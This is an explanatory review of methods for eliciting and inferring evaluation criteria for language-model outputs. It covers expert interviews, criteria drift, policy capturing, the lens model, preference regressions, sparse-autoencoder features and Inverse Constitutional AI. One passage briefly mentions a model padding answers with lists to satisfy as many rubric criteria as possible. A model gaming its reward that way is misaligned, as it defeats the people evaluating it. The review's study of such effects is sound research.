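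But the agents lacked more than the experts' reasoning. They had a minimal task description and some example answers, saw none of the experts' labels, and could revise their work only once. The developers of the expert-guided judge had about 230 labelled sources to tune it on and could keep refining it until its agreement with the labels stopped improving or matched the experts'. The agents also had to guess the panel's definition of a bad source, which included all informal and commercial content. An agent with a different but sensible definition would have scored badly.

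A fairer test would compare one agent given the labels and as many revisions as it needed, but not the written standards, with another given the standards without the labels. If the agent with labels did as well as the expert-guided judge, the interviews would have added little to the judge's accuracy, though they might still have produced standards that people can read and dispute. Isolating the effect of the interviews would also require standards written by experts who hadn't been interviewed. The researchers leave experiments that separate these contributions to future work. For now, the comparison shows that a capable model doesn't produce a panel's definitions from a short description.

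Choma and colleagues report a less favorable result from a first attempt. A model judge scored 13 pieces of training material using criteria it had helped to write, and they compared its scores with 60 expert ratings. The correlation was 0.31, the rank correlation was 0.37, and the model tended to give slightly higher scores than the experts. They call the alignment "promising" and expect more revision to improve it, but they don't report any further rounds.

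### Criteria change as people use them

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues found that people often don't know what they want before they start marking, although the process so far assumes that experts do. The researchers asked nine people who built software with language models to develop checks for a simple task, in which a model picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. The participants' criteria changed as they graded outputs, which the researchers called criteria drift.

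Some participants added a criterion when they met a new kind of mistake. Others kept a criterion but changed its meaning. Two of them at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One of these two also admitted giving bad grades to outputs that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Another participant said of the criteria, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

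The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade some outputs to find their criteria. Both participants who graded some before choosing criteria found doing so useful, and one who hadn't said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. This is another reason to have the clinician start with real pages.

Drift can improve criteria, since a new kind of mistake may deserve a new criterion. But a marker's standards can also shift towards whatever they keep seeing. If forty trainees in a row rule out a heart attack without evidence, the clinician may start to accept that reasoning. The tweet study can't show how likely this is, because its participants spent at most 40 minutes on a task with little at stake for them. Someone who has judged diagnostic arguments for twenty years may have steadier criteria.

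Later researchers have mostly tried to make drift part of the process. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a system that adds criteria while a model trains, as new weaknesses appear. One added criterion penalised answers for listing too much, which a model might otherwise do to satisfy as many criteria as possible.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a system that tries to show users the relevant criteria from the start. A language model compares records, such as student essays or patients in a mass-casualty exercise, and derives criteria from the differences it mentions. Users can then edit the criteria, correct individual scores and change the scoring rules. When the researchers supplied each dataset's own scoring rules, Attune's scores exactly matched the experts' for 86% of the patients and 58% of the essays,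 compared with 78% and 41% for ordinary prompting with the same rules.

Eight experts from healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried the system. They added one or two criteria or deleted up to three, and then rarely returned to the list. Criteria drawn from the whole dataset may leave less to discover. But the experts had only 35 to 40 minutes, and a plausible list may also have discouraged them from looking for anything else. When a criterion they added turned out to be false for every record, some felt reassured that the list was complete, but this shows only that no record had that quality. Chopra and colleagues warn that the criteria come from the model's after-the-fact explanations, so users shouldn't treat them as the causes of its scores.

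Goldfarb and colleagues take the opposite approach and freeze the standards once the labelling protocol is final. After that they change only the judge, so nobody can make the judge look better by redefining the labels. The drawback is that they can't update the rubric to cover a new kind of mistake until the next version.

A researcher can also measure drift and correct for it. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, with control ideas in both. The researchers subtracted the change in each person's ratings of the control ideas from that person's later ratings of AI-generated ideas. The clinician could do something similar by marking the same five pages in January and June, provided she had forgotten her January marks by then. If her scores for those pages fell by half a point on average, a similar fall on the new pages would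 not be evidence that the trainees' work had got worse.

### What happened in one team

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team wrote criteria with ordinary limits on time and money. Szymanski spent 12 weeks in 2025 with three developers at an American university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers drafted criteria from online guides to best practice, but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts, who edited the draft in a shared document.

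The experts found the task confusing. They were supposed to judge the criteria that a model would use to judge the chatbot, but several kept judging the chatbot itself. One said it took time to relate the criteria to their own work and asked to see the criteria in advance. When the experts compared the model judge's scores with their own opinions, they found mismatches and tried to fix the criteria's wording. But they made only minor edits because they couldn't rerun the judge to see whether a change had helped. One expert suggested letting them change a phrase and see how the scores changed.

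The team next asked experts to rate chatbot conversations using the finished criteria. This proved too tedious because they had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, and justify each rating. The developers took over the rating, reasoning that the workshops had given them a fair idea of how the experts would rate. The study describes no test of that belief. So non-experts drafted the criteria, experts amended them, and non-experts then applied them.

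The developers also used the scores to decide which criteria mattered. If most scores on a criterion were perfect, the technical lead said, "maybe that criterion is not important", and they tried another that might distinguish their chatbot from a rival model. This is sensible for comparing two models, but it can remove criteria that experts consider essential. For example, a clinician would fail a trainee who didn't check a patient's allergies, even if nearly every other trainee remembered to.

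This was one team at one institution, but its shortcuts are probably common, since experts' time is expensive everywhere. Some experts also worried about giving their "tips and tricks" to a system that might imitate them. They agreed to help partly because they trusted their own university, and said they would be less comfortable helping a company.

### Can a list of criteria ever be complete?

A team that avoids all these shortcuts could still face an older objection. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that criteria fixed in advance often misrepresent the quality of complex work because the method itself is flawed. Even if markers made no errors, he claims, many pieces would get a different grade if markers judged the work as a whole instead of adding up scores on separate criteria.

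He distinguishes a single quality, such as clear organisation, from the quality of the whole. A marker who judges holistically forms an overall view first and then finds the criteria that explain it, which can differ from one piece to the next. Suppose a trainee notices that the blood results in the notes must belong to another patient, and refuses to argue for any diagnosis until someone repeats the tests. The trainee weighs no alternatives and proposes no treatment, so the page would get almost no marks under the clinician's rubric, even though the clinician might think it the best page of the year.

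Sadler limits the claim to open-ended work such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. He excludes tasks whose criteria fully define quality, such as some engineering problems where only a solution's correctness, efficiency and handling of hard cases matter. He also accepts that some of his objections don't apply when the marker considers the separate ratings and then makes a fresh overall judgement instead of adding them up.

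The main reply to critics of rubrics is *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020), which examined 27 publications that criticised them. It found that few of the criticisms had direct or strong evidence behind them, and that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Many critics also assumed that teachers use rubrics only for grading. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, which summarises the review, most of the remaining criticisms no longer apply when teachers use rubrics to help students improve.

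This reply helps teachers more than it helps anyone building an automatic marker, because Sadler objects to using rubrics to score finished work. Weak evidence that rubrics miss something also doesn't show that they capture everything. A better reply starts from Sadler's admission that his argument presupposes a "true" appraisal of each work, which nobody can determine independently. When the clinician's overall verdict and her rubric disagree, the rubric may have missed a real merit, or the halo effect may have misled her.

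The clinician's disagreements with the rubric are still worth recording. She can give her overall verdict on a new set of pages before anyone scores them with the rubric, and the researcher can then show her the pages where her verdict and the score differ most. Sometimes she will name a missing criterion, such as noticing that the notes are unreliable, and sometimes she will decide that she was wrong about the page. Criteria drift suggests that her list will never be complete, since new kinds of pages will keep leading her to new criteria. But if only one page in fifty needs an unwritten criterion, the rubric could still be used for most of the marking, provided that markers can set its score aside for that page.

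## How can criteria be inferred from choices by regression?

Interviewers can learn only what the clinician can tell them. With her verdicts on enough pages, a researcher can also use regression to find how much weight each measured quality must carry to reproduce those verdicts. Psychologists call this policy capturing. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, proposed fitting such models to learn "what is on the corn judge's mind", as Dawes (1979) recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

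### Policy capturing

The researcher first describes every page by the same set of cues, each of which has to be a number. The clinician scores the pages, and the researcher fits the equation

Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + b_kX_k + e

Y is the judge's score, the X's are the cues, the b's are the weights, and e is the error, the part of the score that the cues don't explain. The weights are usually estimated by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The set of weights is called the judge's "policy".

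Suppose she gives each of four pages a score out of 10, and the researcher records whether each page includes a finding against a heart attack and whether it mentions the awkward temperature.

| Page | Finding against a heart attack | Admits the temperature | Her score | Score from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 9.25 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 7 | 6.75 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 4 | 3.75 |
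| 4 | No | No | 1 | 1.25 |

Each combination occurs once, so each weight is the difference between two averages. Pages with a finding against a heart attack average 8 and the others 2.5, which gives a weight of 5.5. Pages that mention the temperature average 6.5 and the others 4, which gives a weight of 2.5. The regression predicts 1.25 for a page with neither.

The weights of these two cues can be compared directly because both cues are yes-or-no. A weight for length, measured per word, would look tiny by comparison, so researchers usually convert all cues to a common scale before comparing weights.

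Four pages are far too few. Dawes recommends 15 or 20 cases for each cue, because with fewer the fitted weights tend to predict new cases no better than equal weights. Ten cues would therefore require 150 to 200 pages.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reports that a simple weighted sum can predict the judgements of many kinds of clinical judges about as well as their own repeated judgements agree with each other. This doesn't show that the judges are adding anything up, because a weighted sum can closely match the results of many different rules, as long as more of each quality leads to a higher score. Dawes describes an experiment in which people learned to estimate the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness. The experimenters had set the values by multiplying these qualities in pairs and adding the products, yet a plain sum of the three qualities correlated .97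 with the values.

### The lens model

A policy can describe the judge well and still be a bad policy. The lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates these questions by treating the judgement and the outcome as two functions of the same cues. The clinician's outcome could be the share of each trainee's diagnoses that turn out right over the following year. The researcher fits one regression to her scores and another to the outcomes. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects them:

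r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- r_a, the judge's achievement, is the correlation between her scores and the outcomes.
- R_e is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes.
- R_s is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts her scores. Researchers usually read it as her consistency.
- G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, so it is high when her weights work much like the best ones.
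- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if she picks up something useful that the weighted sums miss.

Suppose G is 0.9, R_e is 0.6, R_s is 0.8 and C is 0.1. Then the clinician's achievement is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. If the researcher replaced her with the regression fitted to her own scores, its predictions would correlate with the outcomes at G·R_e, or 0.54. The model would do better than she does because it applies her weights the same way every time. If C were 0.3, she would reach about 0.58 and beat her model, because what she noticed beyond the cues would add more accuracy than her inconsistency removed.

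Regression can recover criteria that experts share but that predict the outcome poorly. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) describes a study in which Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn. The experts largely agreed with each other, and a regression closely reproduced their predictions. But the regression's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield, and its weights showed that the experts relied too much on the length of the ear. A panel of clinicians could likewise agree on a criterion, and pass any test of inter-rater agreement, even if the criterion had little to do with good diagnosis.

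### Models that outperform their judges

Goldberg compared 29 clinical psychologists with regression models of their judgements. Using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, each psychologist had judged how likely each of 861 patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg regressed each psychologist's judgements on the scores, then compared both the judgements and the model's predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses.

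On average, G was .68, R_e was .46, R_s was .77 and C was .08. The typical psychologist's judgements correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated .31. The gain was small, but 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. Even when Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the models were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

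Goldberg's explanation is that people get tired, bored and distracted, so they judge the same case differently on different days. Regression removes this random variation. Averaging many judges does too, and it worked better in these data. The pooled judgement of all 29 psychologists reached .35, and replacing it with a model of itself lowered the figure to .33.

Dawes tested whether the models captured the judges' expertise without their errors. He compared them with models whose weights he and a colleague had drawn at random, keeping only the right direction for each cue. They also tested models that weighted every cue equally. The figures are average correlations with the outcome.

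| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better. So the judges' particular weights added little, and their knowledge of what to look at added more. In another study that Dawes describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did.

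Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues usually rank cases in a similar order. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of .80. A clinician who cares twice as much about ruling out alternatives as about admitting awkward findings would therefore agree on most pages with one who does the reverse. Someone building an automatic marker can get by with rough weights, but it is hard to find out which quality a clinician values most, because rather wrong weights will predict her verdicts nearly as well as the right ones.

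Dawes knew of one published exception to the rule that models of judges outperform the judges themselves. Loan officers classified 74% of firms correctly as solvent or heading for bankruptcy, while models of the officers' judgments classified 72% correctly. When Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, which had very lopsided distributions, most of the models outperformed the officers. How a researcher measures a cue can therefore change what the regression seems to show.

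Karelaia and Hogarth later pooled results from 259 task settings in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. On average, the judges' correlation with the outcome was .55, and their models' was .64. The models' advantage was larger when judges were inconsistent or inexperienced, and smaller when judges had to find the cues themselves, as the clinician does when she reads a page. In those settings C averaged .13, compared with .03 where researchers supplied the cues, which suggests that the judges were using information the researchers hadn't measured.

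The figure for the models is an estimate from the lens model equation, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that only new cases can really test a model. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also criticizes earlier reviews for not correcting for problems such as measurement error, and makes those corrections for 31 studies.

All these studies rated judges by how close they came to a later outcome, such as a diagnosis, grade or bankruptcy. No such outcome is available for most arguments or chatbot answers. A model of the clinician might still be useful there, because it would apply the same standard to the fortieth page of the evening as to the first, but these studies don't show that its verdicts would be better than hers.

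### Finding criteria in the readers' disagreements

In policy capturing, someone must first choose and measure the cues. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, started from the grades alone. They had many readers grade the same student essays to learn why people who judge writing for college admission disagree. More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or the preferences of individual readers.

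They used factor analysis to separate shared preferences from noise. The method is to take the correlation between every two readers' grades and look for a few underlying tendencies that would produce all of these correlations. Suppose four clinicians grade the same pages. Anna's and Ben's grades correlate at .7, as do Carla's and David's, but every other correlation is only .2. The clinicians seem to form two schools. The researcher then looks for pages that one school likes and the other doesn't, and tries to work out what those pages have in common. If Anna and Ben consistently prefer the blunter pages, the criterion may be decisiveness.

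The schools of readers found by Diederich and his colleagues are usually described by what the readers paid most attention to: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics or wording. These names are interpretations, because the analysis only groups the readers. In a small study, the groups can also arise by chance. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had applied the same approach to 20 readers and 38 essays. They found considerable general agreement and three weak groups, which they thought might reflect schools of thought or chance.

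Looking for schools of thought among the experts before running a regression can prevent it from missing a criterion. If half the clinicians reward decisiveness and half penalise it equally, a single regression on everyone's grades will give decisiveness a weight near zero, although it matters to all of them.

### From scores to choices between texts

Most data on language models records choices instead of scores, so researchers use logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a choice from the differences between two responses:

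Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + β_kd_k)

Here d₁ is the amount of the first feature in response A minus the amount in response B, and the other d terms are defined the same way for the other features. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The constant α accounts for any tendency to choose whichever response is in position A.

Suppose the clinician's weights are 1.2 for each alternative diagnosis that a page rules out and 0.3 for each extra hundred words. Page A rules out two more alternatives than page B but is a hundred words shorter. If α is zero, the sum is 2 × 1.2 − 0.3 = 2.1, so the equation predicts that she will choose A about 89% of the time. Each additional alternative that a page rules out multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

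Anything the two pages share, including the patient, has a difference of zero and drops out of the equation. This keeps the equation simple, but a rule that depends on the patient then needs its own cue. The clinician would let a 25-year-old wait until morning but not a 70-year-old, so a single weight for proposing to wait would average two opposite verdicts.

The larger difficulty is deciding which features to measure. A researcher can test politeness, humour and length, but will learn nothing about features they didn't think to include. Few people would have thought to measure whether a page contains a plan for "tomorrow morning" before the clinician mentioned it.

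### Letting the data supply the features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, infer criteria without listing them in advance. Their method first finds how paired responses tend to differ, then checks which of these differences predict people's choices.

It first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting B's list from A's describes numerically how the two responses differ, but no person could interpret the result.

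The researchers then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few parts:

e_A − e_B ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂

Each v is a fixed direction that the network learns from the whole dataset, and each z measures how strongly a particular pair differs in that direction. On average, only four of the 32 z's can be nonzero for each pair. Because the network can use so few directions per pair, it does best when each one represents a difference that recurs across the dataset, such as one response using emojis and the other not. A positive z means that A has more of the feature, and a negative z means that B does. When the researchers allowed more features, the extra ones were mostly redundant and harder to interpret.

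Next, a language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what separates the responses. The researchers collect five such descriptions for each feature. Another model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response in each pair fits each description better. The researchers keep the description whose marks best match the feature's actual values, and drop the feature if even that description fails a strict significance test.

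They use the human choices only at this point. For each feature, they fit a logistic regression with two inputs, the feature and the difference in word count. They report how much a response's predicted chance of winning changes when it has more of the feature than the other response, holding the difference in length constant.

A single clinician probably couldn't supply enough data for this. By Dawes's rule of thumb, weighting 32 features together would take about 500 to 650 comparisons. The network presumably needs many more pairs to learn the features, but the clinician wouldn't have to judge the extra ones, because the features come only from the texts.

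### What a dataset can measure and what people prefer

The order of these steps lets the researchers distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference is measurable if the feature it concerns varies between paired responses, so that choices could reveal it, and expressed if that feature predicts the choices. If both trainees always rule out a heart attack, the clinician's choices can't show that she cares whether they do, even if she would reject any page that didn't rule one out.

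Whoever generates the responses decides much of what annotators' choices can reveal, just as an interviewer does by choosing the cases for a repertory grid. For example, annotators for both PRISM and Community Alignment were instructed to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with a contentious question at all. Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to write four answers with diverse values, and they differed more in content, such as whether they brought up environmental issues.

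Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets and concentrated on five. HH-RLHF contains judgements about whether AI answers are helpful and harmless. LMArena is a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots, and the Reddit data compares comments by their upvotes. PKU-SafeRLHF concerns safety, and the fifth dataset is a mixture called Tulu 3. The table gives some of the features found in these five.

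| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
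| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps over advice about mindset | +17 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

A few preferences, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting, were common across datasets. Most were specific to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets. For example, Reddit users and LMArena voters liked flippant jokes, while HH-RLHF's annotators disliked them. A developer who pools these datasets to train one model therefore combines criteria that partly cancel out.

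The method also found some differences between annotators. In Community Alignment, people mostly preferred lists to paragraphs, but they varied more on this preference than on any other. The researchers gave each annotator a separate weight and estimated that 18% leaned towards paragraphs. An average weight would have hidden those people, as it would hide the clinicians who reward decisiveness.

There is some evidence that the features correspond to what people think they are judging. Some annotators had written explanations of their choices, which the method never saw. About 60% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four features active for the pair of responses, compared with a third for features that weren't active. A language model judged the matches, and the matching was loose, since a third of explanations matched by chance.

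*What's In My Human Feedback?* also compared its features with principles proposed by a language model using Findeis and colleagues' method. It tested ten from each method on each of five datasets. Controlling for length and the other features or principles from the same method, 43 of the 50 features and 28 of the 50 principles predicted choices. The principles tended to be more general, and they missed the dislike of refusals on LMArena. This comparison comes only from the developers of the method that performed better. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* made a separate comparison using AI judges and also found that sparse autoencoders recovered more interpretable features than the alternatives.

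Short descriptions leave out much of what a feature responds to, and Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before relying on one. The 32 features also miss part of what a larger model can predict about people's choices, especially in HH-RLHF.

### When a weighted sum is the wrong shape

All these regressions add up weighted features, which describes some criteria poorly. Suppose the clinician scores the reasoning and the safety of the plan from 0 to 10, and her overall score is always the lower of the two. In the sample, every plan scores 9 or 10 for safety, and the reasoning scores range from 2 to 8. The overall score therefore equals the reasoning score, and a regression gives reasoning a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0. The researcher might then drop safety from the rubric. If a later page has a dangerous plan and scores 8 for reasoning and 1 for safety, the regression predicts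 an overall score of 8, but the clinician gives it 1.

In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) study how to learn an overall score from scores on separate criteria without assuming that the overall score is a weighted sum. They assume only that raising the score on one criterion, with the others unchanged, never lowers the overall score. Fitting such a rule is called isotonic regression, and it allows for thresholds, overriding conditions and criteria that matter only in combination. They prove that for some of these rules, a linear model predicts about as badly as random guessing, and that a linear model can rank two criteria in the wrong order of importance when some kinds of case are much rarer than others.

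People often include thresholds when they describe their own rules. Kitch and Shah cite a study of who should get a kidney first, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't express.

A rule with so few restrictions can fit chance patterns in the data. Their algorithm therefore penalizes departures from the best linear model. It sets the size of the penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the rule to part of the data and testing it on the rest. If the evaluators do add up weighted criteria, the fitted rule stays close to a linear model.

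Tripadvisor guests rate hotels on things like rooms and location, as well as on the whole stay. On these ratings, the algorithm reduced the avoidable part of the prediction error by as much as 69% compared with linear regression. But the gain in predicting guests' ratings was modest, because they vary so much for other reasons. This makes the result easier to reconcile with Dawes's, since a weighted sum can predict noisy ratings quite well and still misrepresent the rule behind them.

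Kitch and Shah also applied the method to reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference whose reviewers score each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation before giving an overall rating. Contribution was by far the best predictor of the overall rating. They compared each reviewer's rating with what reviewers in general would give a paper with the same three scores. Using a simplified model of how the conference decides, they estimated that nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer combined the scores as reviewers generally do. Some of those differences may be good judgement, though, because a reviewer may see a merit that none of the three scores covers.

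The criterion scores are also the reviewers' own opinions, so the reviewers' overall impression may have raised or lowered them (the halo effect). The regression would then find that contribution predicts the overall rating, even though the overall impression partly influenced the contribution score.

People sometimes prefer a moderate amount of a quality to a large amount. PRISM's annotators disliked both answers that asserted definite opinions and answers that expressed none. Neither a straight line nor an isotonic rule can describe a preference for the middle, so a researcher would have to replace "confidence" with something like "how well the confidence fits the evidence".

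### Length and other confounders

A weight can also be misleading because a cue tends to occur together with something else the judge likes. Length is the best-known case in judgements of text. Suppose the clinician gives 2 points for every alternative that a page rules out and doesn't care about length. Suppose also that, because ruling things out takes words, pages rule out half an alternative more on average for every extra hundred words. A researcher who measures only length will find that scores rise by 2 × 0.5, or 1 point, per hundred words. This weight will predict scores on similar pages, but a trainee won't gain marks by padding a page.

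Including both cues in the regression separates their effects if the pages contain enough exceptions, such as long pages that rule out nothing. If the two cues have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). At a correlation of .9 this factor is about 5.3, so the researcher would need roughly five times as many pages to estimate the weights as precisely as with uncorrelated cues. If the cues always occur together, the regression can't separate their effects, however many pages are included.

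This is why Movva and colleagues hold the difference in word count constant, so that a feature doesn't get credit just for appearing in longer responses. The adjustment assumes that length has a steady effect, and it doesn't remove other confounders. It can also hide part of a feature's real influence. If annotators like lists partly because lists make an answer longer and more thorough-looking, the adjusted estimate leaves that part out.

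The 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment shows that a weight can be badly misleading even after this adjustment. When the researchers read the examples, they found that people had mostly asked about something else, and the answers that brought up sustainability were off topic. The annotators were probably judging relevance. Hostility to environmental concerns is a less likely explanation, since 75% of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on these choices could still learn to avoid sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

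A feature that regression links to human choices can affect what a language model learns from them, whether or not it caused those choices. On LMArena, researchers took the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the labels for the preferred and rejected responses. They then trained a reward model, which predicts human preferences, on the altered data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no measurable loss in its other abilities. The regression did not show whether voters disliked refusals themselves or wanted the content they had asked for.

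A researcher can avoid these problems by testing matched versions of a page, as with the clinician's remark about the raised temperature. The four pages in the first table contain every combination of two cues, and adding length as a third would require eight. This design keeps the effect of one cue from being attributed to another, but it makes the pages less realistic. Most of the laboratory studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed used cues with little or no relation to each other, whereas in field studies the cues overlapped more and judges could use one in place of another. If longer pages are usually more thorough on her ward, a busy clinician may judge thoroughness by length, then stop doing so after reading a few long pages with no useful content.

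## How do language models turn choices into written principles?

A researcher can show a language model two trainees' pages, tell it which one the clinician chose, and ask it for possible reasons in ordinary words, instead of weighing measured features. Many of the suggestions will be wrong or useless, so researchers ask for a large number and use the clinician's other choices to decide which to keep.

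Findeis and colleagues call this problem Inverse Constitutional AI and state it as

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) over all constitutions c with |c| ≤ n

Here p_o stands for the recorded choices, p_M(c) for the choices a language model M makes when it follows the constitution c, and n for the largest number of principles allowed in c. Because the formula includes M, the best constitution for one model may not be the best for another. Nobody can try every possible constitution, so the researchers search for a good one in five steps.

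### The five steps of Inverse Constitutional AI

1. **Generate.** The model sees one pair of responses and which of them won, and proposes several short rules that might explain the choice. It does this twice for each pair, with two different prompts.
2. **Cluster.** An algorithm called k-means groups rules with similar embeddings.
3. **Sample.** The program picks one rule at random from each group and discards the rest as near-duplicates.
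4. **Test.** For every remaining rule and every pair, the model answers which response the rule favours, or that the rule doesn't apply.
5. **Filter.** The program drops rules that don't help to recover the recorded choices, and rules that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n, usually five.

The first step uses two prompts. One just asks why the annotator chose this response. The other tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad responses, and asks for rules that name a fault. Given the two pages about the woman with the knee replacement, the first prompt might produce "select the response that rules out a heart attack", and the second "select the response that hedges too much". Findeis and colleagues added the second prompt because a single prompt rarely produced rules about both virtues and faults.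 People sometimes reward faults, which a model that proposed only virtues would miss.

Both prompts limit each rule to ten words. This keeps the list readable but leaves little room for exceptions, such as the clinician's willingness to let a 25-year-old wait until morning.

The random choice in the third step can also discard a good rule. "Rules out a heart attack" and "mentions a heart attack" could easily fall into the same group, and the model would then test only one of them, picked at random. Using more groups makes this less likely, but it means testing more rules, and more of them will be duplicates. The researchers can therefore cluster the best rules again at the end to remove duplicates.

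The last two steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues replaced them with a random draw from the clustered rules, the lists did worse on all four datasets. They settled on five rules after finding that longer lists brought little improvement on artificial data with three underlying rules. They warn that other data may need a different number.

### Coverage and accuracy

The fourth step produces a record of votes for each principle, which Clifford and colleagues summarise with two measures. Coverage is the share of comparisons to which the principle applies. Accuracy is the share of those comparisons on which its vote matches the recorded choice.

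Suppose the clinician has compared ten pairs of pages, and a model has proposed three principles:

- P1: select the page that asks for the blood tests to be repeated.
- P2: select the page that is better reasoned.
- P3: select the page that gives a finding against each alternative it names.

The table shows which page she chose and how each principle voted. A dash means that the principle didn't apply.

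| Comparison | Her choice | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | A | A |
| 2 | B | – | B | B |
| 3 | B | – | B | – |
| 4 | A | A | B | – |
| 5 | B | – | B | B |
| 6 | B | – | B | A |
| 7 | A | – | A | A |
| 8 | B | – | A | B |
| 9 | B | – | B | – |
| 10 | A | – | A | – |
| **Coverage** | | 10% | 100% | 60% |
| **Accuracy** | | 100% | 80% | 83% |
| **Correct minus incorrect** | | 1 | 6 | 4 |

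P1 is perfectly accurate, but it applies only to comparison 4 out of the ten. That accuracy is weak evidence, because the model probably wrote P1 to fit that comparison. P2 applies to all ten and usually agrees with her, but it would teach a trainee nothing. The model had to judge which page was better reasoned by its own standard, and that standard produced the 80% agreement. A trainee could use only P3, but the ranking in the fifth step puts P2 first because neither coverage nor accuracy measures vagueness.

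Lists of written principles can include some that are accurate but rarely apply and others that apply often but predict choices poorly. Findeis and colleagues tested principles on 648 comparisons from AlpacaEval, a dataset of human choices between model answers. One principle, which favours "ambiguous or non-committal language", applied to only one comparison (0.2%) and predicted that choice correctly. Another, which favours the response that is "more concise and structured", applied to 98.6% of the comparisons and was right on 47.4% of them. It also combines two qualities, so when one response is shorter and the other is better organised, the model has to choose which quality to favour. The testing prompt probably also raises coverage, because it instructs the model to vote even when it is unsure.

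An accuracy well below 50% can be informative. On the same data, a principle favouring the "overly general and vague" response was right only 30% of the time, which suggests that people tend to reject such responses. The filter would drop this principle, and its opposite could enter the list only if the model had proposed it separately.

### Removing narrow principles and rewriting weak ones

Clifford and colleagues found that the usual way of generating principles often produced very narrow ones. In one case, 30 principles chosen from 520 AlpacaEval comparisons had a median coverage of 0.4% and a median accuracy of 100%, so the typical principle applied to about two comparisons and was right on both. On new comparisons, the median accuracy fell to about 60%.

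The way they chose the 30 principles may have contributed to this. They repeatedly added whichever principle most improved a majority vote of the whole list, instead of ranking principles by correct minus incorrect votes. In the clinician's example, P2 would come first because it gets eight comparisons right. Adding P3 would lower the total to seven if ties go to page A, because P2 and P3 favor different pages in comparisons 6 and 8. Adding P1 would raise it to nine, because it corrects P2's mistake on comparison 4. So this procedure would choose P1, the narrow principle, over P3, the useful one. Findeis and colleagues' 10% cut-off would also have removed a principle that applied to two comparisons in 520.

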